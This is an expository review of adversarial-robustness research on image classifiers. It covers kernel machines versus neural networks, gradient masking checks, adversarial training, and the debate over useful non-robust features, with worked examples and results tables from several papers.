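Yadav and colleagues worked mainly with three sets of small greyscale images, each with 60,000 training examples: Fashion-MNIST (clothing), KMNIST (handwritten Japanese characters) and QMNIST (digits). They trained kernel machines with squared error (kernel ridge regression), hinge loss (support vector machines) and cross-entropy (kernel logistic regression). The kernel was either Gaussian or Laplacian. The Laplacian, exp(−‖x − x′‖/ℓ), has a sharp peak at x = x′, where the Gaussian is smooth. They tuned the models for clean accuracy and then measured robust accuracy, the share of test images the model still classifies correctly under attack.

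The table gives their results on Fashion-MNIST against projected gradient descent, with no adversarial training for any of the models. LeNet is a small convolutional network, and WideResNet is a much larger one.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| WideResNet | 93.6% | 0.0% |
| LeNet | 90.5% | 26.9% |
| 50,000 Gaussian random features, cross-entropy | 89.7% | 42.9% |
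| Gaussian support vector machine | 89.6% | 50.7% |
| Laplacian ridge regression | 90.3% | 66.3% |
| Laplacian support vector machine | 90.0% | 69.1% |
| Gaussian logistic regression | 87.0% | 72.3% |
| Laplacian logistic regression | 88.2% | 73.0% |

The most striking result was on KMNIST at the large perturbation budget of 40/255, where Gaussian logistic regression kept 73.4% accuracy, compared with 28.0% for an adversarially trained LeNet, 20.1% for an adversarially trained fully connected network, 16.2% for a Gaussian support vector machine and 12.5% for Gaussian ridge regression. But logistic regression had lower clean accuracy than almost all the other models. The comparison also favors it somewhat, because the networks were trained against attacks of only 16/255.

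The loss function alone does not explain the 73.4%, because Laplacian logistic regression uses the same loss and kept only 12.5% on KMNIST at this budget. The comparison with Gaussian ridge regression does not isolate the effect of the loss either, because Yadav and colleagues searched different ranges of length scales for the two models and fitted them by different procedures. They chose the learning rate for logistic regression and a ridge penalty for ridge regression, so the two models may also differ in how closely they fit the training labels.

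Yadav and colleagues conclude that kernel machines are more robust than networks with ordinary training. This holds at every budget tested on Fashion-MNIST, but on KMNIST it depends on the budget. At 8/255, WideResNet kept 95.0% accuracy, LeNet 87.3% and Laplacian ridge regression 86.7%. At 20/255 the order was reversed, with Laplacian ridge regression at 69.5%, LeNet at 57.6% and WideResNet at 30.7%. The networks' accuracy starts to fall at a larger budget on this dataset, but then falls much faster.

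Results on tabular data were mixed. A fully connected network was clearly more robust than the kernel models on census records, but a recursive feature machine was the best model on a dataset of phishing websites. A recursive feature machine is a kernel machine that learns a linear rescaling of its inputs from the average outer product of its own gradients, which stretches the directions along which its output changes most. On photographed house numbers (SVHN), this rescaling raised the clean accuracy of a narrow Gaussian kernel from 62.6% to 82.5% but lowered its robust accuracy at 8/255 from 34.4% to 21.3%. Singular-vector methods use the same stretched directions for universal attacks, which suggests that recursive feature machines would be more vulnerable to those attacks.

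### Gradient masking

Robust accuracy is only as reliable as the attack used to measure it. Gradient masking occurs when a model's gradients give an attacker little useful information even though successful perturbations exist nearby. Gradient-based attacks then fail, and the model looks more robust than it is.

To check for this, Yadav and colleagues used SPSA, an attack that needs only the values of the loss L. It draws a random vector Δ whose entries are +1 or −1, evaluates the loss on both sides of the input, and uses

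Δ·(L(x + aΔ) − L(x − aΔ))/(2a)

as a rough estimate of the gradient, averaged over 16 or more such vectors. The estimate is noisy, so SPSA should do less damage than an attack with the exact gradient. If it does more, something is wrong with the gradients.

Classifiers built on random features for the Laplacian kernel appeared much more robust under projected gradient descent than under SPSA. With 50,000 features on KMNIST and a budget of 8/255, robust accuracy was 84.6% under projected gradient descent but 30.1% under SPSA. At 40/255, it was 71.2% under projected gradient descent and 8.1% under SPSA, which is below the 10% expected from guessing. Without the SPSA results, this classifier would have looked nearly as robust as the best model in the study.

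Yadav and colleagues trace the failure to the random frequencies. The features are waves such as cos(ω·x), and for the Laplacian kernel the frequencies ω come from a heavy-tailed Cauchy distribution, so some are very large. A wave with amplitude 0.001 and frequency 10,000 has a slope of up to 10 but changes the output by at most 0.002. Such waves can dominate the exact gradient. SPSA averages most of them out by comparing points a small distance apart. With a = 0.001, the wave in this example contributes at most 1 to the estimated slope.

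The same ripples make sensitivity a poor measure of how fragile these models are. Their gradients are steep, which under the theory would imply fragility, but a short step along them changes the output little. The models are fragile because of the smoother variation beneath the ripples.

Every other model in the study passed the check, including the Gaussian random-feature classifiers (49.2% accuracy under SPSA, compared with 42.9% in the table). But passing is weak evidence, because SPSA can be a much weaker attack. Against Laplacian ridge regression on KMNIST at 40/255, it left 61.4% accuracy where projected gradient descent left 13.5%, so a gradient attack could miss many adversarial examples and still outperform SPSA. The check is also less informative for narrow kernels, whose outputs are nearly constant away from the training points, because an attack that compares output values then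 gets even less information than one that uses gradients. The published table for Gaussian logistic regression covers Fashion-MNIST and QMNIST but not KMNIST, the source of the 73.4%. A stronger test would compute perturbations on a different model and transfer them, which often overcomes masking.

### When more features help

Yadav and colleagues varied the number of random features from 10,000 to 60,000. With Gaussian features, robust accuracy rose steadily with the number of features under both attacks, whether the loss was squared error or cross-entropy. With Laplacian features and cross-entropy, it also rose, even when measured by SPSA. With Laplacian features and squared error, robust accuracy varied erratically, although clean accuracy kept improving.

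They argue that this casts doubt on whether Hassani and Javanmard's result holds in practice, and they suspect the problem is its assumption that the data are isotropic, meaning that they have equal variance in every direction. But their experiments do not test that result, because they trained the random-feature classifiers on clean images, whereas the theorem concerns adversarial training. They also used a ridge penalty of at least 0.001, which limits how closely a model can fit noise.

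What extra features can contribute depends on the task. A linear rule needs only about d features. In the image experiments, the features approximate a Gaussian kernel, and too few of them distort both the output and its gradient. Adding features reduces this distortion, so robustness can rise until the classifier matches the kernel machine. At 50,000 features, the classifier may still not have been close to matching it. Its robust accuracy in the table is 42.9%, compared with 72.3% for logistic regression with the exact kernel, though the two were tuned separately.

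The suspicion about isotropy is reasonable, and a formula from Vilucchio and colleagues supports it. For a linear rule w*, a linear model w and Gaussian inputs with covariance Σ, the probability that an attack of length ε can flip the prediction without changing the true score is

2Φ(ε·‖w⊥‖/√(wᵀΣw)) − 1,

where w⊥ is the part of w perpendicular to w* and Φ is the normal distribution function. Suppose d = 10,000, inputs have length about 100, and w has length 1 and a cosine of 0.5 with w*. With equal variance in every direction, an attack of length 1 succeeds on 61% of inputs. If a tenth of the total variance lies along w*, the outputs become much larger relative to the attack, and it succeeds on only 4%. Image data also concentrate their variance in relatively few directions, though these need not be the ones that determine the label.

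Hassani and Javanmard also measure squared error, while Yadav and colleagues count correct classifications. Halving every output changes the squared error but none of the predicted classes. Under strong attacks, a model that always outputs zero has the lower squared error, even though it cannot classify anything.

In the two-class tasks, which had about 12,000 training images, Gaussian classifiers with 20,000 features were again more robust than those with 5,000. This makes it less of a concern that the number of features k never exceeded the number of training images N in the ten-class tasks.

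The sensitivity theorem is easier to reconcile with these results because its lower bound on sensitivity does not depend on width, and a model can become steadily more robust as it approaches that bound. Several of the theorem's conditions also fail here. It assumes an exact fit to noisy labels, which the ridge penalty prevents, and it requires N to be well below d^(3/2), which is about 22,000 for images with 784 pixels.

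Theory does not consistently predict that wider models are less robust, either. In the model that Vilucchio and colleagues use in place of random features, extra features can improve robustness because they add directions to the readout that an attack on the hidden variables cannot reach. If much of the readout's weight lies in those directions, the attack shifts the score less relative to the score's usual size. In Hassani and Javanmard's setting, the attacker can exploit the slopes of the nonlinear remainder, so this weight adds to the gradient instead of weakening the attack.

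In *Over-parameterization and Adversarial Robustness in Neural Networks*, Gupta, Chen and colleagues (2024) describe a similarly contradictory literature on networks that train all their layers, and they suspected that failed attacks were the cause. They trained three types of network at ten widths each, on MNIST or CIFAR-10, and attacked them with projected gradient descent and with AutoAttack, a collection of four attacks that includes a gradient-free one. They also used a diagnostic tool to check for six known ways in which gradient attacks fail, and found none. The wider networks were more robust for all three types. Gupta and colleagues used weight decay and kept the checkpoint with the best validation accuracy, so their experiments, like the image experiments with random features, did not force an exact fit to the training labels.

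### Length scale and the fragility of Gaussian kernels

Earlier studies of Gaussian kernels disagree about their robustness. In *Adversarial Examples in Simpler Settings*, Wang (2021) studied linear and kernel classifiers and found that kernel classifiers are non-robust in ways similar to neural networks. But *A Bayes-Optimal View on Adversarial Examples* (2020) reports that Gaussian support vector machines consistently learned a robust classifier from synthetic images, while standard training of convolutional networks on the same images produced a vulnerable one. The images came from a known distribution for which the best possible classifier was robust, so the vulnerability came from the training method, not the task.

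Part of the disagreement may be about what counts as robust, since one could fairly call the same model fragile or more robust than a network, depending on the perturbation budget. On Fashion-MNIST, the Gaussian support vector machine of Yadav and colleagues kept 50.7% accuracy at a budget of 8/255, nearly twice as much as LeNet. Its accuracy fell to 8.3% at 20/255 and 0.2% at 32/255.

Robustness also depends on the length scale ℓ. When ℓ is small, a few nearby training points decide the prediction, so an attack must move the input far if the classes are far apart. A large ℓ lets an attacker shift the contributions of many training points at once. Yadav and colleagues found that smaller length scales generally made Laplacian ridge regression more robust to strong attacks, with some loss of clean accuracy. For the Gaussian kernel, the effect was less regular and varied between datasets. In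 a family of kernels that runs from the Laplacian to the Gaussian, smoother kernels were less robust on three of the four image datasets.

Earlier work that Yadav and colleagues cite found that narrower Gaussian kernels made support vector machines much harder to attack by gradient descent. Some of that gain may be gradient masking, since gradient descent can stall where a narrow kernel is almost flat, even if a longer step in the right direction would fool the classifier.

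### Adversarial training of kernel machines

Adversarial training is harder for a kernel machine than for a random-feature model, where the learner only has to find k weights. On clean data, the kernel machine's best fit is a weighted sum of similarities to the training points, so there are only finitely many weights to find. This formula no longer applies when an attacker can move those points differently for each candidate function f.

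Yadav and colleagues get around this by replacing the attack with its first-order effect. Under an ℓ∞ budget ε, the best small perturbation changes the output by about ε·‖∇f(x)‖₁, where ‖·‖₁ is the sum of absolute values. The logistic loss has a slope of at most one, so its increase is at most about the same. For two classes they therefore minimize the sum over all training points of

loss(f(xᵢ)) + ε·‖∇f(xᵢ)‖₁,

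plus a ridge penalty. This problem is convex, and its solution is again finite: a weighted sum of the similarities K(x, xᵢ) and their derivatives with respect to xᵢ. Each training point then has d + 1 coefficients instead of one, or 785 for these images. With ten classes the number would be ten times as large. To limit it, Yadav and colleagues make all classes share one direction per training point, at the price of a non-convex problem.

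The method requires a twice differentiable kernel, which rules out the Laplacian. It takes about a day on Fashion-MNIST, while ordinary kernel logistic regression takes half a minute. On KMNIST the resulting Gaussian classifier had a clean accuracy of 88.4%, which fell to 82.4% at a perturbation size of 20/255. It was the most robust model when Yadav and colleagues estimated the smallest successful perturbation for each image. On Fashion-MNIST it also had the lowest clean accuracy of all the models they compared, possibly because the penalty treats the loss as having slope one everywhere. The loss is nearly flat at points the model classifies confidently, so the penalty discourages steep gradients even where an attack would do little harm.

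Ribeiro, Vävinggren and colleagues (2025), in *Kernel Learning with Adversarial Features*, let the attacker perturb the features instead of the input. A kernel machine is linear in its features φ(x), which may be infinitely many, so this attack has an exact solution. A feature perturbation of length at most ρ can move the output by at most ρ‖f‖ in either direction, where ‖f‖ is the length of the weight vector in feature space. The worst squared error is therefore

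(|y − f(x)| + ρ‖f‖)².

This loss has the same form as Hassani and Javanmard's, with ρ‖f‖ in place of ε·G. It is convex in f, and Ribeiro and colleagues minimize it by solving a series of ordinary kernel ridge regressions. After each regression, they recompute the ridge penalty and reweight the training points, giving less weight to those with large errors.

Perturbing the features also protects the inputs. If a change in the input moves its features by at most ρ, the attacker in feature space could have made the same move, so the formula is an upper bound on the damage. For a Gaussian kernel with length scale ℓ, the squared distance between the features of x and x′ is 2 − 2K(x, x′). For small ρ, this covers every input perturbation of length up to about ρℓ. (The budget table in the paper implies a larger radius, because it has ρ where this calculation gives ρ².)

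The bound can be very loose, because most directions in feature space do not correspond to any change in the input. For ℓ = 2 and images with 784 pixels, an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 allows perturbations with an ℓ2 length of up to 0.88, so ρ must be about 0.43 to cover them. Since |f(x)| cannot exceed ‖f‖ for this kernel, a model that outputs 1 anywhere has ‖f‖ of at least 1. The formula then adds at least 0.43 to every error, and usually far more. Yadav and colleagues call earlier feature-space methods over-conservative for the same reason.

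Ribeiro and colleagues also use the method for ordinary prediction. If ρ shrinks like 1/√N, their error bounds hold without knowing the noise level, while a comparable guarantee for ridge regression requires knowing it. In their tests, the default setting often did about as well as ridge regression with a cross-validated penalty.

### Universal attacks

None of these studies measured a universal attack. Hassani and Javanmard, Yadav and colleagues, Gupta and colleagues, Ribeiro and colleagues, and Vilucchio and colleagues all let the attacker choose a new perturbation for each input. In Vilucchio and colleagues' linear model, however, the best direction is the same for every input, up to sign.

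Their results still limit the fooling rate of a universal perturbation to at most 100% minus the robust accuracy. On Fashion-MNIST at 8/255, that limit is 27.7% for Gaussian logistic regression and 57.1% for the classifier with 50,000 random features, assuming the gradient attacks succeeded on every input that can be fooled. For WideResNet, the limit is 100%.

The actual rates could be far lower. The closest measurement for random features is the small simulation by Dohmatob, Guo and Goibert, which allowed a different step for each input. Length scale would be the natural thing to vary in an experiment with kernel machines, because it affects how similar the gradients are at different inputs.

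## Useful features that are not robust

The direction β that makes a random-feature model fragile points from one class towards the other, so it also contains much of what the model has learned. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued that a similar reliance on non-robust features makes trained networks vulnerable. Their paper defines these features precisely and uses specially built datasets to show that networks use them.

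### Usefulness and robust usefulness

Suppose there are two classes, with labels y = +1 and y = −1. A feature is any function g that turns an input into a real number, shifted and scaled so that it has mean zero and variance one over the data. It is ρ-useful, for some ρ > 0, if

E[y·g(x)] ≥ ρ.

A feature's usefulness is the largest such ρ. It equals the feature's average agreement with the label and cannot exceed 1. Flipping the sign of a feature with a negative correlation makes it useful.

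Now let an attacker choose a perturbation δ from a permitted set, such as all vectors of length at most ε. The feature is γ-robustly useful, for some γ > 0, if

E[min over δ of y·g(x + δ)] ≥ γ.

Strictly, the minimum is an infimum. A useful, non-robust feature has usefulness clearly above zero but fails this condition for every γ ≥ 0, so the attacker can make its average correlation with the label negative.

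The minimum is inside the expectation, so the attacker picks δ after seeing the input and its label. If it were outside, the attacker would have to choose one δ for all inputs, which is a much weaker attack. The definition also keeps the original input's label y, so it only makes sense for perturbations too small to change the correct answer.

"Feature" has a much wider meaning in this section than in "random-feature model". A random feature φ(v·x), like the activation of a neuron in a trained network, is one coordinate of a hidden layer. Here a feature is a function of the input that has been centred and scaled, so the term also covers the average brightness of a photograph and the entire output of a classifier.

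In the framework of Ilyas and colleagues, a classifier predicts a label from the sign of a weighted sum of features. Ordinary training rewards a feature only for its usefulness, whether or not the feature is robust.

### A linear feature

Take Gaussian inputs whose d coordinates are independent with variance one, and let

g(x) = β·x/‖β‖ and y = sign(g(x)).

Since g(x) is a standard normal variable, its usefulness is the average of its absolute value, √(2/π) or about 0.80. If the attacker has an ℓ2 budget of ε, the worst perturbation is −ε·y·β/‖β‖, which lowers y·g by exactly ε at every input. The robust usefulness is therefore

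0.80 − ε.

A step of length 1 brings it to −0.20, which makes g a non-robust feature. When d = 10,000, the inputs have length 100, so the step is 1% of their length.

The attack adds the same vector, up to sign, to every input. If the sign is also the same for every input and the classes are balanced, the correlation stays at 0.80.

The linear component β·x of a random-feature model, scaled to variance one, is a feature of this kind. If the labels follow a linear rule w*·x and β has cosine c with w*, the component has usefulness 0.80c and robust usefulness 0.80c − ε. With c = 0.93 and ε = 1, these are 0.74 and −0.26, so the component can be a non-robust feature in the strict sense. However, under a linear rule, a step of length 1 along β also changes many of the true labels, and the definition does not account for this.

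The inputs need not have equal variance in every direction. Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, showed that for inputs with covariance Σ, the feature a·x/√(aᵀΣa) has robust usefulness

usefulness − ε·‖a‖\*/√(aᵀΣa).

For an ℓ2 budget, ‖a‖\* is the ordinary length of a, and the second term is ε divided by the standard deviation of the data along a. Since usefulness cannot exceed 1, a direction cannot be a robust feature if the standard deviation along it is less than ε. For an ℓ∞ budget, ‖a‖\* is the sum of the absolute values of a's entries. If β has normally distributed entries and d = 10,000, the second term in the example above is about 80ε, so changing each coordinate by 0.01 removes all of the feature's usefulness.

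### Training sets built from one network's features

Nobody can list all the features of a photograph, so Ilyas and colleagues used trained networks to select them. For their first experiment, they adversarially trained a ResNet-50, a 50-layer convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, which is about 2% of the length of a uniformly mid-grey CIFAR-10 image (28). They treated the activations in the network's second-to-last layer as features because the final layer is linear in them.

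For each training image x, they picked another training image at random and used 1,000 steps of gradient descent to change its pixels so that the robust network's activations nearly matched those for x. They gave the resulting image x's label. The starting image was unrelated to that label, so any pattern that the robust network ignores should no longer predict it. They then trained a new network on these images in the ordinary way, without attacks, and tested it on the original test set. As a control, they repeated the construction with the activations of an ordinary network.

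| Training | Clean accuracy | ε = 0.25 | ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training on the original images | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial training on the original images | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Ordinary training on the "robust" images | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Ordinary training on the control images | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

Changing only the data raised robust accuracy at ε = 0.25 from 4.5% to 48.2%. Gradient masking seems unlikely to explain this, because the accuracy levelled off as the attack increased to 2,500 steps. Networks with a different architecture gave the same results, so the new images do not merely encode the weights of the network that produced them.

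The new network was still far less robust than the adversarially trained one. At ε = 0.25, its accuracy was 77.3% on its own training images, 62.5% on unseen images made by the same procedure, and 48.3% on ordinary test images, so overfitting and the change in the type of image both contribute to the gap. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment and measured 42.2% accuracy at an ℓ∞ budget of 3/255 but only 2.0% at the larger budget of 8/255, where adversarial training kept 61.6%. They conclude that the "robust" images still contain non-robust features, which a network learns again through ordinary training.

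### Learning from mislabelled images

The second experiment tests whether non-robust features are enough to classify clean images. Ilyas and colleagues trained an ordinary network and then did the following for every training image:

1. Choose a target class t.
2. Use projected gradient descent to find a perturbation of ℓ2 length at most 0.5 that makes the network predict t.
3. Store the perturbed image with the label t.

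The resulting dataset looks mislabelled to a person. For example, a photograph of a cat still looks like a cat but is labelled "deer". A new network was trained from scratch on these images alone, then tested on clean images with their correct labels.

With random targets, the second network classified 63.3% of the clean CIFAR-10 test images correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. Accuracy was 87.9% on Restricted ImageNet, which groups some ImageNet classes into nine broad ones such as dogs, birds and insects. The perturbations therefore exploited more than quirks of the first network, since those quirks alone would not have helped the second network classify clean images.

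In a harder version of the experiment, t was always the class after the true one in a fixed order, so every cat was labeled a deer and every deer a dog. Here the visible content does predict the training label, but a network that relied on it would call clean cats deer and score close to zero. The trained networks scored 43.7% on CIFAR-10 and 64.4% on Restricted ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, the network gave the shifted label, such as deer for a cat, for only 16.2% of test images.

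Both scores come from the end of training, because choosing the best moment to stop would have required clean, correctly labelled images, which the experiment was meant to do without. Ilyas and colleagues also tested the two CIFAR-10 networks on CIFAR-10.1, a newer set of similar images. The network trained with random targets scored 55% and the one trained with shifted targets scored 44%, so the result is not an artefact of one much-used test set.

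In a further test, they trained five architectures on the shifted dataset. Adversarial examples from the original ResNet-50 transferred more often to the architectures that learned more from this dataset, as one would expect if attacks transfer because different networks use the same non-robust features.

### Robust features can leak into the perturbations

The experiment with random targets does not rule out learning from robust features. A perturbation too small to reverse a robust feature can still shift it slightly towards the target class, and a new network may learn from that shift over thousands of images.

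For example, an attack on the linear feature g towards a target t = ±1 adds ε·t to g. If t is random, it is unrelated to the original value of g, so the average of t·g(x + δ) is ε. This average is positive for any budget, including ε = 0.1, where g is robust, with a robust usefulness of 0.70. With enough data, a new model could learn g from the perturbations and classify clean inputs well.

If t is instead always the wrong class, −y, the same average is ε − 0.80. The new model then learns g with the correct sign only if ε exceeds 0.80, which is exactly when g is non-robust. So in this example the shifted version of the experiment detects only non-robust features, while the random version also detects robust ones.

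Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, measured the effect on CIFAR-10. Goh trained a robust linear classifier, took its ten linear features, one per class, and fitted a new linear classifier to the relabelled images using nothing else. With random targets, it reached 23.5% accuracy on clean test images. With shifted targets, it reached 6.8%, below the 10% expected from guessing, so the robust features pushed it towards the wrong answers. The 23.5% is a lower bound on leakage, because nonlinear robust features might extract more. (Goh compares it with a total of 88%, which matches the score on Restricted ImageNet. The CIFAR-10 score was 63.3%.)

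Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) replied in *Discussion and Author Responses* that leakage can occur and was one of their main reasons for creating the shifted dataset. They had also run a relevant control, using an adversarially trained network to generate the perturbations. Such a network should use few non-robust features, and small perturbations seldom change its predictions. A new network trained on the resulting images reached 25.2% accuracy with random targets, which leakage could explain, and 5.8% with shifted ones. In the shifted case, it gave the shifted label for 65.5% of test images, so it did learn the visible content when it had no non-robust features to learn from.

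The 43.7% from the shifted dataset is therefore the better evidence. It probably understates how useful the non-robust features are, because the network had to learn them despite misleading visible content.

### The same experiment on other data

*Theoretical Understanding of Learning from Adversarial Perturbations* (Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki, 2024) repeats the experiment with other datasets and attacks. It excludes the true class from the random targets, whereas a uniform choice among ten classes leaves about a tenth of the images correctly labelled. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (Mouton, Rabe and colleagues, 2026) applies the random-target version to five medical datasets, including tissue slides (PathMNIST) and chest X-rays (PneumoniaMNIST), with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. The table gives the accuracy on clean test images after training only on relabelled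 adversarial examples. The Ilyas and Kumano results are for ℓ2 perturbations.

| Study | Dataset | Guessing | Random targets | Shifted targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ilyas and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 10% | 63.3% | 43.7% |
| Crawford and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 10% | 62.0% | 33.4% |
| Kumano and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 10% | 77.1% | 42.8% |
| Kumano and colleagues | MNIST | 10% | 92.9% | 38.4% |
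| Kumano and colleagues | Fashion-MNIST | 10% | 54.8% | 25.1% |
| Mouton and colleagues | PathMNIST | 11% | 59.2% | not tested |
| Mouton and colleagues | PneumoniaMNIST | 50% | 81.6% | not tested |

The main result clearly replicates, but its size depends on the attack. With ℓ∞ perturbations and shifted targets, accuracy was 10.3% on MNIST, no better than guessing, and 51.5% on CIFAR-10. The medical results look strong, but they were obtained with random targets, so some of that accuracy may come from leakage.

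A photograph of a frog labeled "horse" might happen to have a horse in the background. To rule this out, Kumano and colleagues added the perturbations to random noise instead of photographs. Networks trained only on these noise images still scored between 26% and 33% on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. On CIFAR-10 they scored about 10%, possibly because noise differs too much from photographs. This control removes background clues, but not Goh's kind of leakage, which is in the perturbation itself.

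Mouton and colleagues also measured how much accuracy a model loses without non-robust features. On PathMNIST, adversarial training lowered clean accuracy from 88.6% to 76.1%, but raised accuracy from 24.9% to 45.8% on images with artificial corruptions such as blur and noise. Most of their datasets showed a similar pattern. They attribute this pattern to non-robust features, though adversarial training may also protect against corruptions in other ways.

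### Why a model can learn from the perturbations

A simple linear classifier reproduces the result with random targets. Let the first model be w = y₁x₁ + … + y_N x_N. The attack on each xᵢ then adds ε·tᵢ·w/‖w‖, and the same training rule applied to the relabelled data gives

w′ = (t₁x₁ + … + t_N x_N) + N·ε·w/‖w‖.

The first part comes from the visible inputs with their random labels. It points in a random direction and has length about √(Nd). The second part comes from the perturbations, which all add up along w. With d = 10,000, N = 100,000 and ε = 1, the first part has length about 32,000 and the second 100,000. The new classifier then agrees with the old one on about 90% of fresh inputs, although half of its training labels were wrong.

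Kumano and colleagues proved a version of this for two-layer networks with a leaky ReLU activation, which has a small positive slope where ReLU is flat. When the training points are nearly perpendicular, the network's decision boundary is linear, and the second network's boundary splits into the same two parts. The proof requires ε to be at most of order √(d/N), which is unrealistically small for large datasets.

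Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2024), in *Wide Two-Layer Networks can Learn from Adversarial Perturbations*, removed both restrictions for very wide two-layer networks in the lazy regime. With the simplest loss they consider, which is linear in the output, the perturbation computed at xᵢ points along

c₁y₁x₁ + … + c_N y_N x_N,

apart from a remainder of bounded size. The weights c are positive and larger for training points similar to xᵢ. If they were all equal, this would be the universal direction of a random-feature model. The theorem then guarantees that the second network predicts the same class as the first at a given input if two conditions hold there. Both networks' main terms have to be far enough from zero, and these terms must have the same sign. The second condition is close to assuming the conclusion, but one can check it from the data, and it holds when the input correlates consistently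 with the training points of one class.

These theorems explain how perturbations can carry information about the classes, but they do not show that this information is non-robust. The first paper explicitly sets that question aside.

### Vulnerability as a mismatch of distances

To analyse non-robust features exactly, Ilyas and colleagues used two Gaussian classes. The label is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the input is Gaussian with mean y·μ and covariance Σ. The best classifier predicts the sign of

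xᵀΣ⁻¹μ.

The factor Σ⁻¹ makes the classifier measure distance relative to the spread of the data. A change of 0.1 is large in a direction where the inputs vary by 0.05 and negligible where they vary by 10. The limit on the size of the attacker's perturbation is the same in every direction, so the attacker can move an input furthest, as the classifier measures distance, along directions with little variance.

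For example, let the first coordinate have mean ±1 and standard deviation 1, and the second have mean ±0.1 and standard deviation 0.05. The second coordinate is more useful (0.89 against 0.71), but with ε = 0.2 its robust usefulness is −0.89, while the first coordinate's is 0.57. The best classifier gives the second coordinate 40 times the weight of the first, and is right on 98.7% of clean inputs and 9% of attacked ones. A classifier that uses only the first coordinate is right on 84% of clean inputs and 79% of attacked ones.

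The first theorem in the paper describes this mismatch for an attacker who has no fixed budget but pays a price C for the squared length of the perturbation. If the variances in the d directions are s₁, …, s_d, the attack raises the model's loss in proportion to

(1 + 1/(C·s₁ − 1))² + … + (1 + 1/(C·s_d − 1))² − d.

Directions with variance just above 1/C contribute most to the sum. For a given total variance, the sum is smallest when all the variances are equal, in which case the two notions of distance agree.

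The loss here measures how improbable the perturbed input is under its own class, not how often the classifier errs. The mean μ does not appear in the formula, so a low-variance direction contributes even if it does not help tell the classes apart. The theorem therefore concerns the geometry of the data in general. Misclassification occurs only if the classes also differ along the low-variance directions, as they do in the example.

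A second theorem describes adversarial training for small budgets, using a slightly relaxed attacker that becomes equivalent to the original one as d grows. The model still learns the correct mean μ, but it replaces each variance s with

s/2 + 1/λ + √(s/λ + s²/4),

where λ falls as the budget grows. This inflates small variances by a much larger factor than large ones. With λ = 10, the variances in the example go from 1 and 0.0025 to about 1.19 and 0.12. The two coordinates then get nearly equal weight, and accuracy under attack rises from 9% to 79%, while clean accuracy falls from 98.7% to 86%.

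According to the third theorem, adversarial training brings the classifier's gradient closer to the line between the two class means, in the worst case over possible means. In the example, the cosine of the angle between them rises from 0.12 to 0.77. Ilyas and colleagues think this may explain why the gradients of robust image classifiers look more meaningful to people.

### Two ways to build a non-robust feature

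Goh looked for useful, non-robust features in real images, using the task of telling trucks from frogs in CIFAR-10. The candidates were linear features along the singular vectors of the data, which run from smooth patterns with high variance to fine-grained ones with low variance. The fine-grained features were less robust but also less useful, so no single vector was a good example. Goh then built examples by combining vectors.

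The first construction sums all the features below a robustness threshold, each signed to agree with the label. Suppose there are 400 uncorrelated features, each with a usefulness of 0.03, along directions in which the data have a standard deviation of 0.1. Their normalized sum has a usefulness of √400·0.03 = 0.6, but it is exactly as fragile as each feature. With ε = 0.25, the penalty is 0.25/0.1 = 2.5, so the sum's robust usefulness is 0.6 − 2.5 = −1.9. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) uses a similar model for its synthetic data, in which the non-robust features are more numerous than the robust ones but have lower amplitude.

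The second construction mixes equal parts of a robust feature with a usefulness of 0.6 and a feature that is unrelated to the label but as fragile as those above. The mixture has a usefulness of 0.42. An attack on the fragile part alone shifts the mixture by 1.77, which makes its robust usefulness −1.34 or lower. The mixture therefore meets the definition of a useful, non-robust feature, even though its usefulness comes entirely from the robust part. Goh considered this a flaw in the definition and left open how to define features to exclude such mixtures.

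Engstrom and colleagues accepted the point about the definition but argued that their experiment excludes features that mix a robust, useful part with a non-robust, useless part. An attack on such a mixture reverses only the useless part. In the shifted dataset, the robust part would still indicate the original class, so a new network would associate it with the wrong label and fail on clean images. Networks trained on that dataset classify many clean images correctly, so at least some of the features they learn must be both predictive and reversible. This argument is sound, but it applies only to the shifted dataset.

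The linear component of a random-feature model can be a mixture of this second kind. Suppose the labels follow w*·x, the inputs have equal variance in every direction, and β has a cosine of only 0.5 with w* because the model had too little training data. At a budget of ε = 0.5, the true direction w* is a robust feature, with a robust usefulness of 0.30. The model's direction β has a usefulness of 0.40 but a robust usefulness of −0.10, so it is non-robust. It is fragile because of its component perpendicular to w*, which does not predict the labels. The relabelling experiment with shifted targets would reveal this, since a second model trained on enough such data would learn w* with the wrong sign.

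## Robust and non-robust features in a kernel's spectrum

Goh built non-robust features by hand. The relabelling experiments of Ilyas and colleagues show that networks use such features, but do not list them. For a kernel machine, the features can be listed in full. Tsilivis and Kempe (2022), in *What Can the Neural Tangent Kernel Tell Us About Adversarial Robustness?*, split the machine's prediction into one feature per training point, then measured how useful and how robust the leading features are.

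### Eigenfeatures

Write K(x, X) for the list of similarities between x and the training points, so that the kernel machine that fits every label is f(x) = K(x, X)·K⁻¹Y. The similarity matrix K has N perpendicular eigenvectors v_i of length one, with eigenvalues λ_i. Each eigenvector is a pattern over the training set. For example, it might give positive numbers to bright images and negative numbers to dark ones. Applying K⁻¹ divides the part of Y along v_i by λ_i, so the prediction is a sum of N terms of the form

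f⁽ⁱ⁾(x) = λ_i⁻¹ · K(x, X)·v_i · (v_iᵀY).

These terms, f⁽ⁱ⁾, are the eigenfeatures. The factor v_iᵀY measures how closely the labels follow the pattern v_i, and K(x, X)·v_i extends the pattern to a new input. On the training points, f⁽ⁱ⁾ equals v_i(v_iᵀY), and the eigenfeatures sum to the label vector Y.

The formula holds for any kernel, including the random kernel of a finite random-feature model. Tsilivis and Kempe applied it to the NTKs of infinitely wide networks. The gradients of the eigenfeatures also add up to the gradient of f, so we can measure how much each feature contributes to an attack.

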